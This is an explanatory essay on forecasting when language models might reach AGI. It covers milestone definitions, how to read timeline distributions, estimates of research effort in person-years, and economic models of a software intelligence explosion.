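# How much research it would take to turn language models into AGI, and how new models change the forecasts

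## What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers, companies and amateurs publish forecasts of when it will arrive. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are language models, so the forecasts mostly concern how far these models are from AGI and how fast they are improving. Some forecasters expect AI companies to build AGI within a year or two by doing more of what they already do. Others think the remaining work will take decades or require a new idea.

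Two questions underlie this dispute. The first is how much research separates present models from AGI. The second is how much, if at all, each new model's results should change the expected date of AGI.

### How language models are made

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first pretrain the network by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and computer code, adjusting the weights after each prediction to make the right answer more likely. This gives the model its general knowledge and command of language. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can often mark these tasks, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass a set of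 tests. Engineers also build ordinary software around the finished model, called scaffolding, that lets it run code, search the web, keep notes in files and work for hours without a person prompting each step. People usually call a model that works this way an agent.

"Engineering within the current approach" means using more computing power, more efficient algorithms, longer and more varied training tasks, and better scaffolding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that he found it quite plausible that present systems, scaled up massively, could automate all or almost all of AI research. Such systems would not learn on the job as a person does, but very large files of notes, regular updates to the weights and a quick supply of new training tasks might make up for that.

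What counts as the current approach is unclear and changes over time. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, attributes the progress between 2018 and 2023 to larger models and more training data. It counts only one major breakthrough in the two years or so after GPT-4, reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which are the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The leading companies now all train this way, so a forecaster in 2026 regards the method as engineering, though an observer in 2024 could fairly have called it a new paradigm.

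### Who measures and who forecasts

METR is a nonprofit that tests leading AI models to find out what they can do and what risks they pose. Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI models, the computing power behind them and their test scores. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its members now revise their forecasts every few months.

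Two of these groups' measures come up often. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, and its 80% horizon would be shorter. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, computes its own version, called AECI.

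People can agree on such numbers and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can expect fast gains and still think AGI is far off. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference is that Lifland thinks benchmarks reveal more about the distance to AGI than Erdil does. A surprisingly high score should therefore shift Lifland's date a good deal and Erdil's much less, even if both had predicted the same score.

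### The milestones

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped forecasting "AGI" because people mean too many things by the term. It forecasts narrower milestones instead.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder (AC) exists once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For its calculations, the project defines an AC more exactly as AI that, if put into a company today on 5% of that company's computing power, would get as much coding done as all the human coders working without AI. Because this definition compares AI alone with people alone, a company could have an AC and still keep its engineers, if engineers and AI together did better than AI by itself.

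The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the comparison to research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Besides coding, research requires deciding which experiments to run with limited computing power and what to conclude from them, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A SAR must qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the company's computing power, match the taste of a research staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher.

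Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work, and it is what the project means when it writes "AGI". Under the exact definition, a system with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare should be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but half of the country's AI computing power should be enough for any tenth of them. A SAR could fall well short of this, because it might be excellent at AI research but poor at reading images or dealing with clients. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the step from SAR to TED-AI to be quick, since a SAR could work on building better AI. The AI Futures Project also models that step, but calls its own conversion of research ability into general ability very rough.

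Companies set other targets. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, pieced together a definition from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By this definition, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The computing power used to train it can run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. Greenblatt turned this description into three checkable criteria: whether AI can run AI research without human help, whether it can do nearly all the remote work of a given scientific laboratory or company in most fields, and whether it can do the vast majority of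 remote white-collar jobs.

Forecasting questions for the public are meant to be checkable. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all answered one about the year when AI could replace 99% of existing fully remote jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord used their answers in *Broad Timelines* (2026). But when a reader pressed him to adopt such precise definitions, he objected that the forecast would then depend on the last 1% of jobs, and that people may keep some of those because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with how capable AI is.

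Part of the spread in published dates comes from these differences in definition. At the turn of 2026, Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of an AC by the middle of 2032. His 50% date for TED-AI was January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). He has since moved both dates, but they were two and a half years apart even though one person made both forecasts from the same evidence. A headline could defensibly have reported either as "the date for AGI".

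A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a far larger gap. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of every human occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation, and a difference in difficulty can hardly explain a gap of 69 years. The answers also depended heavily on how the questions asked for dates and probabilities. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI, which seems a natural explanation.

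Forecasts also differ in whether they predict what AI could do or what it actually does. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. His median estimate is that AI will take another ten years to be doing half of those jobs, because companies have to adopt it first and regulators have to let them.

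Better definitions would not settle every disagreement. Greenblatt read Anthropic's statements as claiming something like a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. In late 2025, he put the chance at about 6%, using his own precise version of Anthropic's target. Some comparisons also ignore differences between targets for convenience. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts fifteen forecasts under a single definition, which FutureSearch admits is a stretch for some of the forecasters.

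### How to read a timeline

Forecasters call their predictions timelines. A timeline is a probability distribution over when a milestone will arrive. For each date, it gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The single year in headlines is usually the median, the date at which this chance reaches 50%.

The distributions are lopsided, with a long tail of later dates. Ord reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for TED-AI to arrive, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance on either side.

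Much of the long right-hand side arises because progress at half the expected pace delays the date by more than progress at double the pace brings it forward. Suppose the remaining work would take four years at the expected pace. At double the pace it would take two years, so the date would come two years earlier. At half the pace it would take eight, so the date would come four years later. In a reply to a reader, an AI Futures Project author added that computing power and the number of researchers are likely to grow more slowly in later years, so a milestone that the field misses in the fast years may take a long time to arrive.

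The median therefore comes before the mean, the probability-weighted average date. At the end of 2025, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The mean is lowest if all the probability falls on the earliest dates these figures allow: 10% at the start of 2026, 40% at mid-2027, 40% at mid-2032 and 10% at 2085. Even then, the mean is early 2035, more than two years after the median.

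0.1 × 2026 + 0.4 × 2027.5 + 0.4 × 2032.5 + 0.1 × 2085 ≈ 2035.1

Even in this artificial case, the mean is more than two years later than the median, and with a realistic spread it is much later. A forecast that includes some chance of the milestone never arriving has no finite mean, which is a good reason to quote medians.

The mode, or single most likely year, can also be confused with the median. When *AI 2027* came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, though 2027 was still his mode. When the project published new forecasts around the start of 2026, several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, compared the old mode with newer figures based on medians, which made the change of mind look larger than it was.

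Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have also been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Before that, the project's supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed they did not.

The condition excludes deliberate delay but not scarcity, and the project's model still lets growth in computing power and staff slow down. To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to judge how likely politics is to cause a deliberate delay. If someone gives a SAR a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date at full speed, and a pause a 25% chance of preventing it, the unconditional forecast is 45%. Because their forecast was conditional, Lifland and colleagues could write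 in November 2026 that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and call for an industry-wide pause in the same post.

Prediction sites such as Metaculus, which score members of the public on their forecasts of events, have no such condition unless a question's wording includes one. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore give different dates for the same milestone if one forecast on Metaculus and the other followed the AI Futures Project's rules, and the Metaculus date should be later.

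## Counting research effort in person-years

A person-year is the work one person does in a year. To estimate how long it will take to get from present models to AGI, forecasters can divide the estimated person-years of research remaining by the number that companies put in each year. AI systems now do part of the research, so forecasters count their labour too, multiplying the number of copies running by how many times faster than a person each copy works. Ten copies at five times human speed count as fifty people.

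The conversion can produce very large numbers. In the spring of 2025 Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn much as the human brain does, asked what all the labour in one of *AI 2027*'s estimates could be for. Eli Lifland replied. He had specialised in the scenario's forecasts of timelines and of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing people (AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*).

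### A month of research in October 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company builds an AI researcher better than any human one and runs hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Byrnes took most of their labour to be going into artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. ASI is a more distant target than AGI. For October 2027 the scenario has 330,000 copies thinking at 57 times human speed, and Byrnes multiplied:

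330,000 × 57 ÷ 12 ≈ 1,570,000 person-years in one month

A team of 100 people would need about 15,700 years to do that much work. Byrnes wondered whether the figure assumed that the company used all its chips for thinking and none for experiments, which would make the true amount smaller. Lifland said it did not. The estimate divides the chips between thinking and experiments, and its numbers of copies and their speeds cover only the thinking.

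His own objection concerned parallel work. A workforce of 330,000 copies has 3,300 copies for every member of a 100-person team. Byrnes's sum treats those 3,300 as the equal of one researcher working 3,300 times faster. But copies working side by side duplicate one another's ideas, have to coordinate, and cannot build on a result until somebody has it. Lifland suggested that 3,300 copies might be worth more like one researcher at 50 times the speed. The month then comes to:

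50 × 57 ÷ 12 ≈ 240 years of work by a 100-person team

The discount reduces the total from 1.57 million person-years to 24,000, a factor of 66 (3,300 ÷ 50). Both calculations use the same number of copies running at the same speed.

Forecasters often write this penalty as an exponent, λ: N workers in parallel are worth N^λ times one worker, with λ somewhere between 0 and 1. Lifland's fifty-for-3,300 corresponds to a λ of about 0.48. The AI Futures Project's later model uses about 0.5 for coding labour, which amounts to taking the square root. Small changes in λ move the result a long way:

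| λ | What 3,300 copies are worth, in single researchers | October 2027, in years of a 100-person team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 3,300 | 15,700 |
| 0.7 | 290 | 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 270 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 54 |

Nobody has ever run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, so any value of λ at this scale is an extrapolation.

Because of the penalty on parallel work, a total in person-years means little unless the team size is given. With λ at 0.5, the research done in October 2027 equals 270 years of work by a 100-person team (27,000 person-years), 86 years by a 1,000-person team (86,000 person-years), or 2,700 years by one person.

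The figure of 240 years overstates what the copies could do in a month, because a human team would have 240 years of experiments to learn from and the copies have only one month of computing power, as Lifland himself pointed out. The scenario accounts for this. In September 2027 its 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed, but algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than usual because the company is short of computing power for experiments.

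The figure is better understood as an estimate of the labour the company would have available, though Byrnes had described it as an estimate of the work that ASI might take. The scenario's team worked out how many chips the company would own and how many copies a share of them could run. For March 2027, they calculated that 6% of the company's computing power would run about 200,000 copies of that month's model at 30 times human speed. Lifland told AXRP that the team did much of the computing forecast early and largely carried it over into the story. A company with that many chips, and too few of them free for experiments, would sensibly keep adding copies until one more was worth almost nothing. The scenario would therefore still be consistent if the 1.57 million person-years included a great deal of nearly worthless thinking.

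Lifland imagined the copies putting huge effort into designing each experiment, because experiments are scarce, and into implementing and interpreting each one quickly. They would also pursue more conceptual research, but much of it would be wasted, and most of the ideas that survived would still need a lot of experimenting before they worked.

### Rival estimates of what remains

Byrnes expected a far smaller total. He thinks ASI will come from a different kind of AI, not from language models, because he believes a fairly simple learning algorithm underlies human intelligence and nobody has found it yet. He guessed that once this new kind of AI could do anything importantly useful, reaching full superintelligence would take dozens or hundreds more person-years. A little later, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he lowered his guess to between 0 and 30 person-years.

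Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years starts only when the new kind of AI is already doing impressive work that language models cannot do, and he thinks getting that far takes most of the effort. His example of research that has not reached that point is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi. Such programs play superbly but have almost no economic use. If something like them turned out to be close to the right design, the estimate would leave out the decades of research that had already gone into it. Byrnes gives no person-year figure for the work before his starting point. In 2025, he roughly estimated that AGI was 5 to 25 years away.

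Lifland estimated that hundreds or perhaps low thousands of person-years of relevant research were then going into frontier AI each year. He thought the gap between importantly useful AI and ASI was probably wider than one year of progress at that rate, though he was not more than 90% confident. After accounting for diminishing returns, the shortage of computing power and the inefficiency of working in parallel, he concluded that closing the gap would take thousands of person-years at the very least and likely many more. He gave about a 5% chance to progress faster than Byrnes described.

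The two men disagreed less about language models than you might think from these numbers. Lifland also leaned towards expecting large changes in method before ASI, and he thought language models were more likely to become superhuman coders than superintelligences. But he would not have restarted the count when the method changed.

Ignoring the penalty for parallel work, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would do 30 person-years of research in eleven days and 300 in less than four months. It would need five years for 5,000 person-years, a figure that fits Lifland's "thousands". His discounted month from the scenario would take the laboratory 24 years, and Byrnes's undiscounted version would take nearly 1,600.

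Lifland's minimum of 5,000 person-years is largely consistent with the scenario he helped to write, even though the scenario's AI workforce would do that much work in a little over two hours at face value, or in six days after the 66-fold discount. In the scenario, algorithms improve 50 times faster than usual, so a month brings about four years of ordinary progress. If ordinary progress takes 1,000 person-years a year, the middle of Lifland's range, human researchers would have needed about 4,000 person-years, along with four years of experiments, to get as far. The AIs do about 1.6 million person-years of thinking to make the same progress. The "millions" and the "thousands" can both be right, because a person-year of thinking with hardly any experiments produces a tiny fraction of the progress that an ordinary one does.

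Another participant in the discussion doubted that the labour total measured the difficulty of the problem at all. The participant argued that the leading laboratories work by trial and error with little theory, running many experiments at once, most of which lead nowhere or yield little information. AI researchers who worked the same way, only faster, might well use a million person-years. The effort depends on the method, just as opening a four-digit lock may take 10,000 attempts by trying every code but only one for somebody who works out the code. If AI became able to switch to a better way of doing research, the participant expected the remaining work to shrink dramatically.

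This is a fair point about what person-years measure, and it weakens any inference from the labour spent on a problem to its difficulty. It gives less support to a small estimate of the research needed, because a shortcut saves no labour until somebody finds it, and the search also takes labour. A forecaster who expects companies to keep tinkering should count the labour that tinkering takes, even if a cleverer approach might have needed less.

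Another participant defended the large totals by saying that the world is complicated and that deep mastery of every field might take a lot of work. Byrnes asked whether some of the person-years would then go to metallurgy and others to injection-moulding machinery. He pointed out that language models can answer textbook questions about injection moulding although no researcher worked on teaching them about it in particular, and that evolution shaped human brains on the African savannah, where there were no such machines. The other participant accepted that this might happen again but was not sure that deep understanding would come as easily as textbook knowledge had. Byrnes's examples show that general learning ability can replace a great deal of field-by-field work, but not how much research it takes to produce that ability, which is where the two estimates differ.

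### Why a headcount is not an amount of effort

Researchers' hours are not interchangeable, mainly because people differ in research taste, but adding up workers assumes that they are. *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, leaves taste out of its definition of a superhuman coder. The system must implement experiments as well as the company's best coder and 30 times as fast, but it does not have to come up with the ideas or decide which ones should get computing power.

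The AI Futures Project's later model treats research taste as a multiplier on how much a researcher learns from each experiment. A median researcher has a taste of 1 and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, so the better researcher learns as much from 100 experiments as the median one does from 370. The project tested the shape of this curve against a survey of twelve people, which it advises taking with a huge grain of salt. If the curve continued unchanged far beyond the human range, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times better than the median researcher's, though the model flattens the curve at high levels. One person who went through the model with its makers had no idea whether anybody could find ideas that good. The same reviewer doubted that the model should average taste across a company's staff, since a handful of top people set the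 direction for everyone else and probably matter more than an average allows.

Taste also takes a long time to acquire. In *AI 2027*, the company finds it the hardest skill to train into its coding models, because feedback takes longer to arrive and there is less data. A commenter on the later model suggested that taste consists of rules of thumb that researchers build up by watching experiments succeed and fail, and that these rules go out of date as the field moves on to unfamiliar problems. If that is right, extra thinking speed cannot replace experience, because a copy that thinks 57 times as fast as a person still has to wait for the same chips to run its experiments.

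The scenario allows a rough comparison of labour with strong and weak research taste. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes superbly but has weak taste, which the scenario counts as 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast. They do 125,000 person-years of coding a month, but algorithms improve only four times faster than usual. Six months later, 300,000 copies of a better model, each a better researcher than any human, put in 1.25 million person-years a month and speed progress up about 50 times. Ten times the labour therefore gives roughly twelve times the speed-up, where the square-root penalty alone would have predicted about three. These numbers are best guesses, so they aren't evidence about real research. They do show how much the scenario assumes the quality of the work matters, which a count of person-years leaves out.

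Effort can also go into the wrong problem. If Byrnes is right about language models, almost none of the work at the large AI companies helps to reach the point from which he counts his 0 to 30 person-years. On his account, the relevant researchers are those publishing small demonstrations of quite different learning methods. He grants that language models will help them, but only as other useful tools have. Somebody who expects language models to discover the new method themselves would count all of the companies' work. Their totals could differ by a factor of a thousand even if they agreed on every staff number.

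*AI 2027* also uses a unit that avoids some of these problems, the number of years each step would take if only humans worked on the software. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the scenario's takeoff forecast, lists the forecast's median estimates, including 3.4 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. This unit assumes an ordinary human staff, which fixes the team's size and quality in advance, so forecasters can state the distance without guessing λ. They still have to guess how much faster an AI workforce would cover it.

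### How many researchers the laboratories have

Published staff numbers cover whole companies. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its staff grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, doubling about every eight months. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from a Financial Times report that relied on two unnamed people.

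Many of the new employees do no research. When Epoch AI analysed job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, sales and related work was the largest category, and sales hiring had risen sharply at both over the previous year. Comparisons of headcount between companies are even less reliable. For Google, Epoch AI counts the staff of Google DeepMind, the main AI division, while its total for OpenAI includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work elsewhere in the company. The companies also differ in what work they contract out.

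If a quarter of the staff did research, an assumption made only to get a sense of scale, Anthropic would have had about 1,300 researchers in September 2026, and OpenAI 2,000 if it met its target. Adding the other leading laboratories would bring the total to several thousand. Lifland's "hundreds or perhaps low thousands" in 2025 is consistent with that, given how fast the companies have grown since. The word "researcher" is also used loosely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies it to everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

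The count should now include AI labour too, but the usual conversion from working time to person-years doesn't suit it. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the human total. Counting an agent's workday as a person's would make the organisation 4.1 times its human size. But running time is a poor guide to work done, because an agent can spend hours waiting for a training run or finish in minutes what would take an expert all day. People at OpenAI also still set the priorities and judge the ideas. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

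Anthropic's filing allows another measure of research effort. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April 2026 the company's own use of its Claude models, valued at the prices it charges customers, exceeded its monthly personnel expenses (excluding pay in shares) for the first time. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 average. Staff numbers had risen 5.6-fold since the end of 2024. These three figures cover different periods, but a forecast of when a given number of person-years will be used up depends largely on which one the forecaster takes as the growth in research effort.

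## How research effort and computing power turn into progress

Extra research effort produces less than proportionate progress, and economists have a standard equation for how much less. Forecasters use it to estimate how much progress would speed up with more AI labour, whether that speed-up would cause further speed-ups, and how soon a shortage of chips would limit it.

### The idea production function

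Economists call the equation the idea production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for an AI company like this:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

- A is the quality of the company's algorithms, meaning how much it gets out of each unit of computing power. If A doubles, the company can train an equally good model with half the computing power, or run twice as many copies of it. dA/dt is the rate at which A improves.
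- L is research labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and F combines the two into a single quantity of research effort.
- λ is the penalty for parallel work described in the last section, between 0 and 1.
- φ captures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. Below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. Above 1, it takes less.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.

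Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ × F^λ ÷ A^(1−φ). The numerator represents research effort, and the denominator represents the difficulty of finding new ideas. For example, if φ is 0.5, a company whose algorithms have become four times better must double F^λ to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity across the American economy halved about every 13 years.

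Progress can stay steady under these conditions only if effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. That requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, this gives the quantity that most of the argument about AI turns on, the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ (1−φ) = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of research effort

The chip figures show that ideas can get harder to find while returns to research stay high. Research effort rose 18-fold over some 43 years, or about 7% a year, while chip density grew about 35% a year. That puts r at around 5, meaning each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of density. For the economy as a whole, the same paper's figures imply an r of roughly 0.3. The r for AI software could plausibly fall anywhere between the two.

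### When automated research speeds itself up

If AI systems can do everything a company's researchers do, the amount of labour, L, depends on how many copies the company can run. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each copy needs. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of copies, so L grows in proportion to A. If research depends only on labour, which is a large assumption, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^λ ÷ A^(1−φ), or A^(φ+λ−1).

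So growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than 1−φ, that is, if r is above 1. Each improvement in the algorithms then supplies more extra labour than the next one requires. If r is below 1, the extra labour falls short, and progress continues but slows down. The first case is often called a software intelligence explosion, because it doesn't require the company to buy more chips.

The table shows the results for λ = 0.5, assuming that the first doubling of A after full automation takes one month. The one-month figure serves only to make the rows comparable.

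| r | Each doubling of A, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | takes 1.68 times as long | 22 years |
| 0.8 | takes 1.09 times as long | 15 months |
| 1 | takes the same time | 10 months |
| 1.2 | takes 0.94 times as long | 8 months |
| 3.6 | takes 0.78 times as long | 4 months |

The rows for r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 are on opposite sides of the threshold, but they differ by only a factor of two over the first thousandfold gain. Whether r is above 1 determines how the process ends, but progress in the first year depends at least as much on how fast the company is moving when automation arrives.

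The table's top and bottom rows are the ends of a range published by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), gives r a median of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers make such estimates by comparing past gains in algorithmic efficiency with past growth in research inputs, then adjusting the result by judgement. Whitfill and Wu describe the underlying evidence, a 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues, as imperfect and mixed across contexts. The range is wide enough to allow either an explosion or a fizzle, and the median is close enough to 1 that a modest correction could move it below 1.

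*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses one such correction, which concerns methods that help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In its invented example, "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each input, makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times more efficient at 10^25. A company that discovers the method and then scales up its training will record a large gain, but part of that gain comes from the extra chips, and a software-only explosion would add hardly any chips.

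Davidson suggests measuring the gain from better algorithms at a constant training scale. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it. The usual calculation gives a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company ran the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain would be 2.5 times.

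Davidson concludes that the effect is small and probably not a serious drag, since companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, before training compute has grown much. That is reasonable, but the effect may still be large enough to matter. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter, so an r of 1.2 would become 0.9. Davidson warns that the numbers are made up and asks companies to publish the real ones.

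Davidson has also built a toy model of the feedback loop, which Lifland and colleagues used as one of several methods in their November 2026 forecast. If a software-only explosion happens, the model implies that superintelligence is around a year away, and so a superhuman AI researcher would arrive sometime in 2027. A reader who thinks r is as likely to be below 1 as above it should give the one-year figure about half the weight and use another method for the other half.

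### What ten times the labour buys

The feedback loop describes how the pace changes over time. A simpler calculation gives the immediate effect of adding labour while everything else stays the same. Its usual form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, multiplies powers of the two inputs together:

pace of algorithmic progress = L^a × K^(1−a)

Here L and K are measured relative to their present levels, so today's pace is 1, and a is the weight on labour. If a is 0.3 and K stays fixed, ten times the labour makes progress about twice as fast, since 10^0.3 ≈ 2. Making progress 1.7 times as fast takes about six times the labour, since 1.7^(1/0.3) ≈ 5.9.

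Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, prefers a weight of 0.55 on labour, though he finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold. He estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which researchers do not speed up, and the other two-thirds from algorithms. For AI progress as a whole to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithmic progress must therefore be 2.05 times as fast.

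| Weight on labour | Algorithmic pace with 10× labour | Labour needed for a 1.7× algorithmic pace | Labour needed for a 1.7× overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0× | 5.9× | 10.9× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 2.6× | 3.7× |
| 0.7 | 5.0× | 2.1× | 2.8× |

This is why Lifland and colleagues insist that the 1.7-fold acceleration they infer for Anthropic is much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in employee productivity. With Greenblatt's weights, that productivity increase would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold.

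Companies and outside forecasters seem to give labour very different weights. In the system card for its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a fourfold rise in staff productivity and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would need an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt's formula requires a 5.3-fold uplift, and he believes the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8-fold. Anthropic's estimate would imply a weight on labour of about 0.25 if it referred to the same kind of uplift as Greenblatt's and two-thirds of progress is algorithmic. Greenblatt suspects that it referred to a different kind, and that the survey behind the fourfold figure captured people's impressions more than any precise quantity.

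"Labour" in his formula means how many times faster every employee would have to work, in meetings as well as in coding, to be as useful without AI as they now are with it. Hiring ten times as many people raises labour less than tenfold because of the penalty for parallel work.

These figures are for the pace of progress at the moment the labour arrives. Greenblatt deliberately leaves out the diminishing returns that follow. If 1−φ is 0.5 and no further inputs are added, a doubled pace falls back to its old level once the algorithms are four times as efficient.

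### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The Cobb-Douglas form implies that enough labour can achieve any pace of progress, even on a fixed number of chips, which may not be true of AI research. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. In the Cobb-Douglas form, σ equals 1. If σ is above 1, labour and experiment compute are substitutes, and a company with too few chips can largely make up for the shortage with more labour. If σ is below 1, they are complements. At 0 they are strict complements, needed in fixed proportions, just as a firm with one lorry gains nothing from a tenth driver.

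The next table repeats the worked example for different values of σ, with computing power fixed. In every row except strict complements, a small increase in labour initially has a weight of 0.3. For strict complements, the company is assumed to have exactly as many chips as its researchers can use.

| How labour and experiments combine | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 100× labour | Labour needed for a 1.7× pace |
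|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 2.9× | 17× | 3.8× |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 2.0× | 4.0× | 5.9× |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.37× | 1.42× | no amount is enough |
| Strict complements (σ = 0) | 1× | 1× | no amount is enough |

With σ at 0.5, the pace can never exceed 1.43, however many copies the company runs. The rows differ modestly for a company with twice the labour but enormously for one with a hundred times as much, so ordinary staff growth provides little evidence about which row applies after automation.

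Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition, φ + λ > 1, still applies. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so the condition becomes φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight on compute. If r is measured with labour and compute growing together, it must then exceed 1.8 when labour's weight is 0.55, and 3.3 when it is 0.3. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ to be above 1. They consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

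There are sensible arguments both that research effort and computing power are substitutes and that they are complements. Researchers with more time to think can design experiments more carefully, drop weak ideas and test the rest at small scale, so they need less computing power. But checking whether an idea works eventually takes computing power.

Whitfill and Wu measured σ from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by using far more chips per person. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek and estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

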